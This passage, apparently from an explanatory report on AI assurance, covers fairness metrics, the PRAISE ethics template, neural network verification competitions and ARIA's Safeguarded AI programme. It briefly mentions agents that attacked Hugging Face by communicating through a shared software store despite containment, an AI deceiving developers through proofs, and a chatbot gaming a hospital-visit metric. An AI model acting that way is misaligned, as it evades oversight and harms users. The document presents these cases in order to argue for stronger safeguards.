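In the roadmap, the UK government judged the market too young for it to certify whole firms (Wiggin, 2025) and planned to build up a profession of AI auditors first. It promised a consortium to build the profession, a skills framework and a fund for new assurance methods. This order seems sensible, because certifying auditors against a weak standard would only make bad audits look better. But it leaves today's buyers with little help in choosing an auditor. Keir Starmer's government, which made these promises, left office in 2026.

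### Why one measure cannot settle fairness

A better auditor would still have to decide what to measure, because a tool can treat two groups equally by one measure and very unequally by another. Suppose a city uses a tool to flag benefits applications that are likely to be incorrect. The share of applications that really are incorrect, called the base rate, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
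|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Incorrect applications | 500 | 200 |
| Incorrect applications that the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| Correct applications that the tool flags | 100 | 40 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 80% | 80% |
| Detection rate (share of incorrect applications flagged) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (share of correct applications flagged) | 20% | 5% |

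The tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it catches the same share of incorrect applications in each. But an honest applicant in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B.

The general formula shows why. For every correct flag, the tool makes (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of correct applications gives:

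false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

For group A, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. For group B, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. The precision and detection rate are the same for both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the base rates. When base rates differ, a tool that catches any true cases can equalise all three measures only if it never wrongly flags anyone.

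Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related theorem in 2016 about risk scores that mean the same probability in every group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are positive cases whichever group they belong to. If a score has this property, its average for positive cases and its average for negative cases can't both be the same in every group, unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

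The city could make the false positive rates equal by giving up something else. If it let group B's rate rise to 20% and kept the detection rate at 80%, the tool would wrongly flag 160 people in that group instead of 40, and only half of its flags there would be right. Reducing group A's rate to 5% would be better for honest applicants. But unless the tool became more accurate, the city would have to flag fewer people in group A and miss more incorrect applications. The base rates may also be wrong if they come from investigators who treated one group more harshly.

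New York's impact ratio adds another conflict. The tool lets 50% of group A and 80% of group B through without a flag, so group A's ratio is 0.63, well below four-fifths. A lottery would give every group a ratio of about 1.00 but would be useless for finding mistakes. Auditors of hiring tools still have a practical reason to use the impact ratio, because nobody can observe how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

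Publishing several measures would help, but somebody still has to decide which matters most for a given use. For a tool that triggers investigations, the false positive rate seems the most important, because it measures how often honest people are wrongly flagged. Amsterdam compared rates of wrongful flags when it tested Smart Check, its welfare model. Choosing which measure to prioritise is a moral judgement, and people outside the organisation can challenge it only if they know the reasons.

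### An argument that a system is ethical

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, propose a template called PRAISE for writing down the reasons a system is ethically acceptable. Its top claim is that using a particular system for a stated purpose, in a stated setting, would be ethically acceptable, which they define to mean that no one affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

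The claim directly below, about justice, is that the system fairly distributes its benefits, its remaining risks and its limits on people's autonomy. Three further arguments support it.

- **Benefit.** Each group that is supposed to gain from the system really does gain, or can realistically expect to.
- **Avoidance of harm.** The developer has identified and managed the dangers to each group. These include discrimination and loss of privacy as well as injury.
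- **Autonomy.** The system doesn't manipulate or deceive people, responds to the considerations they care about, and leaves them able to consent and to intervene when it goes wrong.

Transparency supports all of these arguments, because nobody can judge them without enough true, relevant and understandable information. The principles come from medical ethics, where doctors have used similar ones for decades. Justice has priority because a system could produce large benefits overall while one group suffers most of the harm.

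For each benefit and risk, the developer states its type, likelihood and size, and how it will be monitored over the system's life. An impact ratio of 0.70 could be evidence in the harm argument for a hiring tool. The developer would then have to explain why it chose that measure and why the remaining disadvantage to women was acceptable, neither of which Local Law 144 requires.

### The robo-taxi example

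Porter and colleagues apply the template to an imaginary driverless taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The table shows some of the groups and possible conditions for going ahead.

| Group | Benefits | Risks and limits on autonomy | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, loss of privacy, sharing a taxi with people they find threatening | Guarantees on privacy |
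| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets and cleaner air | Injury, cameras, cars that recognise some people less well than others | Safer streets for vulnerable people, and published air-quality data |
| Human taxi drivers | None, unless somebody provides them | Loss of work | Retraining or other jobs |

The justice argument begins by looking for unacceptable combinations of risks and benefits. No group may bear only risks, and a group that bears risks for very little benefit must receive more benefits or compensation. The plan at first fails this test for the taxi drivers, so the developer has to offer them something meaningful or abandon it. This is probably the most useful part of the template, because a reader can check it by looking for a group with risks and no benefits.

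The developer then asks whether the service would worsen existing inequalities. The taxis might benefit the average passenger but be unusable for disabled residents. Poorer residents might also have to travel further to find affordable transport. Either problem could require a change to the vehicles, the service or the streets.

Finally, experts from several fields meet the affected groups or their representatives to discuss the whole distribution. They compare their intuitions about particular cases with ethical principles and practical facts, such as costs, and adjust the plan until nobody has to make an unacceptable compromise. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. In the example, the council might agree to publish the air-quality figures and reconsider the service if the figures fell below an agreed threshold. Anyone could later check whether the council had kept its promise.

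### Related methods from the Turing Institute and York

Christopher Burr and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, developed a similar method called ethical assurance. A project team begins with a goal such as fairness, makes specific claims about how it designed, built and deployed the system to meet that goal, and attaches evidence to each claim. For a video interview tool, the team might claim that disabled applicants tried the tool before the team chose its final design, and attach records of the sessions and the changes that followed. The method gives the team and the people affected more freedom than PRAISE does to decide what a principle means for their project. This makes the method easier to adapt but makes it harder for a regulator to compare cases.

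The BIG argument, which Habli, McDermid and five colleagues published in 2025, connects ethics more closely to safety engineering. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument is meant to balance safety with concerns such as privacy and fairness, integrate the social and technical evidence so that readers can trace each claim, and follow established safety practice, such as demanding more evidence where the risk is greater. It covers frontier models as well as systems with a single use. A developer of driverless taxis would therefore make the safety and ethics cases together, and would have to show, for example, how a cheaper sensor affected both the fare and the risk to pedestrians.

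### Objections and replies

Munn calls ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated and toothless, because their terms are vague, engineers ignore them and nobody enforces them. Porter and colleagues reply that their template defines its terms, makes room for trade-offs and can include detailed engineering work such as checking training data. They also expect regulators to make ethical concerns harder to ignore. These replies are only partly convincing. The template connects principles to engineering, but it defines an equitable distribution as one that treats people fairly in light of existing injustices, which leaves open what "fairly" means. The template would also have no force unless regulators required ethics cases.

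Critics can also object that developers choose the trade-offs. A developer that draws up the list of affected groups can leave out an inconvenient one, and the finished argument may still look complete. Porter and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they ask whether the list should include the people who mine the metals, the workers who label training data, or future generations. The developer could also use the standard of reasonable rejection to dismiss the taxi drivers' objection as unreasonable.

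One proposal is to include the most vulnerable groups in the discussion and have an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep it focused on a conclusion that everyone affected could accept. This should help, but the company may still choose the representatives and pay the ethicist. It would be better to let outsiders add a group or a harm to the case and require the company to respond in writing before deployment.

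The most worrying objection is that the form may make a weak argument look stronger than it is. A diagram can put the claim that a taxi respects people's autonomy in the same kind of box as the claim that its brakes work, although engineers can test brakes and there is no agreed way to measure autonomy. New York's audits show that companies will present even limited evidence as proof that a tool is unbiased.

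Porter and colleagues accept that the lack of clear measurements is the main practical limitation of their template. They insist that people should use it to support their judgement, not as a checklist, and they want developers to record uncertainty openly. An explicit argument makes weak evidence easier to find if someone competent reads the case, as the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case showed.

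The robo-taxi example is imaginary, so it can't show whether the template improves real decisions. Porter and colleagues suggest testing the template on real systems to see whether it uncovers problems that other methods miss and leads to changes that make the outcome fairer. A city could do this by giving the same proposal to two teams, one with the template and one with an ordinary impact assessment, and asking the people affected which team found the problems that mattered to them.

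## Mathematical proof of safety

Software can now prove that an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) will keep its answer however a picture is altered within set limits. No developer has published a similar proof that a frontier model won't harm people. Frontier models are much larger, but the harder problem is that the proof would need a precise definition of harm and a reliable description of the world in which the model acts.

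### A proof for a tiny network

Many neural networks consist of simple units called ReLUs. Each one calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. This network has two of them:

y = max(0, a + b) − max(0, a − b)

The inputs a and b can be any numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose y sets the speed of a motor that must never run backwards, so the claim to prove is that y is never negative. An engineer could try 10,000 pairs of inputs without finding a negative result, but infinitely many pairs would remain untested.

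A quick way to cover them all is to work out the range of each unit separately.

1. The sum a + b is between 0 and 2, so the first unit outputs between 0 and 2.
2. The difference a − b is between −1 and 1, so the second unit outputs between 0 and 1.
3. Therefore y is between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. For y to be −1, the first unit would have to output 0, which happens only when a is 0, while the second outputs 1, which happens only when a is 1. The calculation allows this impossible combination because it treats the two units as unrelated.

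Splitting the problem into two cases solves it:

- If a ≥ b, the second unit outputs a − b, so y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is never negative.
- If a < b, the second unit outputs 0, so y = a + b, which is never negative either.

These cases cover every pair of inputs, so the claim is proved. If the claim had been that y never exceeds 1.5, the same analysis would have refuted it, because a = b = 1 gives y = 2. A verifier, the software that does this analysis, would return that pair as a counterexample, and anyone could check it by running the network on those inputs.

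Each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ of them, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers therefore first use the quick bounds to find units that need no splitting. In the example, a + b is never negative, so only the second unit has to be split.

### The aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a system that helps drones avoid collisions. It uses the position, direction and speed of another aircraft to advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or to report that the drone is "clear of conflict". An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers developed a prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks of 300 ReLU units each, which together take up less than three megabytes.

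Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a verifier of that name and used it to check ten properties of the networks. These are five of them:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
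| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or gives "clear of conflict" | Refuted for the one network checked |
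| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for the one network checked |

The "weak left" counterexample confirmed a fault that engineers had also seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. But they decided that the behaviour of the 35 networks was acceptable, because those networks tend to repeat their previous advice. In that case the written property was wrong. A failed proof therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a system is unsafe, and somebody has to judge whether the requirement was right.

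The successful proofs also don't show that the aircraft would miss each other. The first property in the table covers aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, with a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. If they were at the same height and flying directly at each other, they would collide in less than a second. A strong turn of three degrees per second would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof shows only that the network doesn't give absurd advice. Katz and colleagues left the question of whether the aircraft would collide to future work, since answering it also requires a mathematical description of how aircraft move.

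Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors but could not guarantee that the errors never affected a result.

### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, including the strong-turn property that Reluplex had failed to settle.

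The table shows some of the results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

| System | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice suits the situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000–680,000 | Its plans break physical and operating limits by no more than a set tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Reworded sentences stay in the right category | 418 | 662 | 0 |
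| Large image classifier | 138 million | Limited changes to pixels don't change the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to pixels don't change the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Size is not the only obstacle. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, combine their inputs in more complicated ways than ReLU networks do. The transformers in the competition had less than a thousandth of the large classifier's parameters, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier, but more than a third of the problems about them remained unsettled. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the tools had 100 seconds for each transformer problem and an average of about 20 minutes for each classifier problem, and some of the classifier problems involved changes to only a single pixel.

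Another tool, Act, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This result deserves caution because the problems' designers had removed those with known counterexamples, so a false claim of proof would probably have gone unnoticed. Act gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition. The tool in fourth place gave 94, and the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, so that users don't have to trust the verifier.

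The sentence classifiers are the closest of these systems to a chatbot. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. Researchers reworded each sentence in many ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then treated the numbers as coordinates and drew the smallest box that contained all the versions. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it, and nobody verified the language model that produced the numbers. A counterexample may be a point that matches no real sentence, so the 662 refutations don't mean that 662 sentences would fool the classifiers.

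### Guaranteed safe AI

All these properties concern what a network outputs for a given input. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want guarantees about the effects of those outputs on the world. Their proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

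Suppose that an AI system controls an insulin pump for a person with diabetes. A much simplified guarantee could look like this, with blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre:

- **World model:** One unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by at most 50. Exercise lowers it by at most another 10 before the insulin wears off.
- **Specification:** Blood sugar must not fall below 70 while a dose is working.
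- **System:** The pump gives one unit only when blood sugar is at least 130, then waits until the dose has worn off.
- **Verifier:** The lowest possible value is 130 − 50 − 10 = 70, so the pump meets the specification.

A real system would be a complicated network instead of a one-line rule, and the guarantee might only limit the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

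| Part | Low level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: people judge safety by intuition | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
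| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They think a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. The ACAS Xu proofs would reach level 9 if not for the rounding problem, but their specification is only at level 3 and they include no model of how aircraft move. The three scales are therefore more informative than a single grade.

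Dalrymple and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers once a system is risky or capable enough. Ideally, the public would decide how much risk the specification allows.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the paper, made a more ambitious proposal in 2023. They want guarantees that extend down to the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. Simple parts such as sensors and memory would come with proofs based on physics, and engineers would combine them into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. Ordinary code that people can verify would replace neural networks wherever possible. Their nearer-term examples include AI chips that provably work only in certain places, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The synthesiser's safety would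 still depend on its specification, since a proof that covers only known pathogens would not rule out a dangerous new one.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, initially led it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had £59 million, some of it for a common language for writing world models and specifications and checking proofs. It also funded six teams to study how specifications could reflect society's values.

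The programme has changed considerably since then. ARIA (2025) had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine learning the programme needed, but dropped this plan shortly before applications closed, expecting that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and ARIA plans to focus more on applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

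ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware work correctly. The projects' targets range from the code on Android devices to systems that contain AI agents. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original aim was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields. Software is a sensible place to start because engineers can often state exactly what a program should do.

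### Harm is hard to specify

Specifying what a chatbot should do is much harder. Suppose a developer wants to prove that its chatbot never gives harmful medical advice. Ibuprofen is harmless for most people but can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease, so the specification would have to account for facts about the user that the chatbot may not know. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but proving this would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs, which nobody has. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

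An easily measured substitute can make matters worse. If the specification were that few users go to hospital within a week of asking for advice, a chatbot could meet it by discouraging people from going when they should. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a specification may have to be very accurate if a capable system is trying to satisfy it.

Proponents of safety proofs say that developers can begin with limited domains, where harm is easier to define. Engineers can't formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, for example, but they can require that a car never hit anything. Developers could also use a rule that is stricter than necessary. A medical chatbot that never recommends a dose can't recommend a wrong one, although it will be less useful.

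Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that most other approaches to AI safety need a precise statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't specific to theirs. This is only partly convincing. A doctor can recognise bad advice in a chatbot's answers without a definition that covers every case, whereas a proof requires the definition in advance and will miss any harm it leaves out.

### When the world model is wrong

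The insulin pump can harm its user even though the proof contains no mistake, because the proof's assumptions may be wrong. If the user runs for a train and the exercise lowers their blood sugar by 30 instead of the assumed 10, it could fall from 130 to 50.

The developer could make the model more conservative by allowing exercise to lower blood sugar by up to 40. The pump would then have to wait until blood sugar reached 160 before giving insulin, since 160 − 50 − 40 = 70. This protects the runner but leaves everyone's blood sugar high for longer, which is also unhealthy. If the specification also limited high blood sugar, perhaps no pump could satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people similarly, by allowing for a range of behaviour instead of predicting what each person will do. But a model that let users inject extra insulin whenever they liked would make the pump's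 safety impossible to prove.

Another reply is to include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a system with a perfect proof will meet its specification for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A pump that takes a reading every five minutes has 105,120 steps a year, so if ε is one in a million, the guarantee for a year is only about 90%. The true figure may be much higher, because an error in the model doesn't always cause harm. But developers would usually have to estimate ε from data. By the 3/n rule for tests without a failure, showing that ε is at most one in a million would take about three million readings, or nearly 29 years of data from one patient.

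Developers can also check the model's assumptions while the system runs. If blood sugar fell faster than the model allowed, the pump could stop giving insulin and sound an alarm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose similar monitors for driverless cars, with a simpler backup system that takes over. This seems essential for any system that deals with people, though the backup must also be safe in conditions that the main model left out.

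Some critics may think the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because an outsider could inspect the pump's model and ask whether it accounts for running. They also argue that if AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That argument is weaker, because an AI needs to find only one way to cause harm, while a guarantee of safety has to cover every way.

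### Proofs about code instead of the network

Developers can avoid some of these problems by verifying the software around the network instead of the network itself. In the pump, a short program could block any dose when blood sugar is below 160. The proof would cover only that program, so the network could be as complicated as needed.

The same approach works when AI writes software. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates a program from one programming language into another. If a verifier proves that the new program behaves the same as the original, it doesn't matter how the model wrote it or whether the model is trustworthy in general. For many uses of AI, this is probably the most practical form of proof.

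Mathematical proof could also help contain AI agents, but only if the world model covers every way they could get out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through a shared software store, so even a correct proof that no agent could connect directly to another would not have stopped them.

### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software took a lot of highly specialised work, and they hoped that AI could do much of it. In 2026, AI systems wrote long proofs of major mathematical results, and software checked every step. The work needed to write a proof is therefore becoming a much smaller obstacle.

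Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the core of a checker can be a few hundred lines of code that people can inspect. An AI system that made a mistake, or tried to deceive its developers, would still have to produce a proof that passed. A regulator could also run the checker instead of relying on the developer's word.

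AI can also build better verifiers. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe made Vibecheck with an AI coding tool in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition with no wrong answers on the main problems. But it doesn't produce proofs that a separate checker can confirm, so users still have to trust the tool.

As proofs become easier to produce, it becomes more important to examine their assumptions. Suppose that an AI system writes the pump's world model as well as the proof, and the model states both that a unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by at most 50 and that it lowers it by at least 60. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so the checker would accept a proof that the pump is safe and also a proof that it isn't. Reviewers could catch this by asking for one realistic patient who fits all the assumptions. They could also change the pump's rule so that it gave insulin at a blood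 sugar of 90, and see whether the safety proof still passed. Neither check would reveal that the model underestimates the effect of running for a train. Finding that error takes medical data and somebody who knows how patients live.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with specifications by proposing them, criticising them and finding cases where two versions give different results. For the pump, one version might forbid blood sugar below 70 at any time, and another might allow it for up to ten minutes. An AI system could produce a realistic example of a day on which only the second version permits a dose before lunch. Doctors and patients would still have to decide which rule they wanted.
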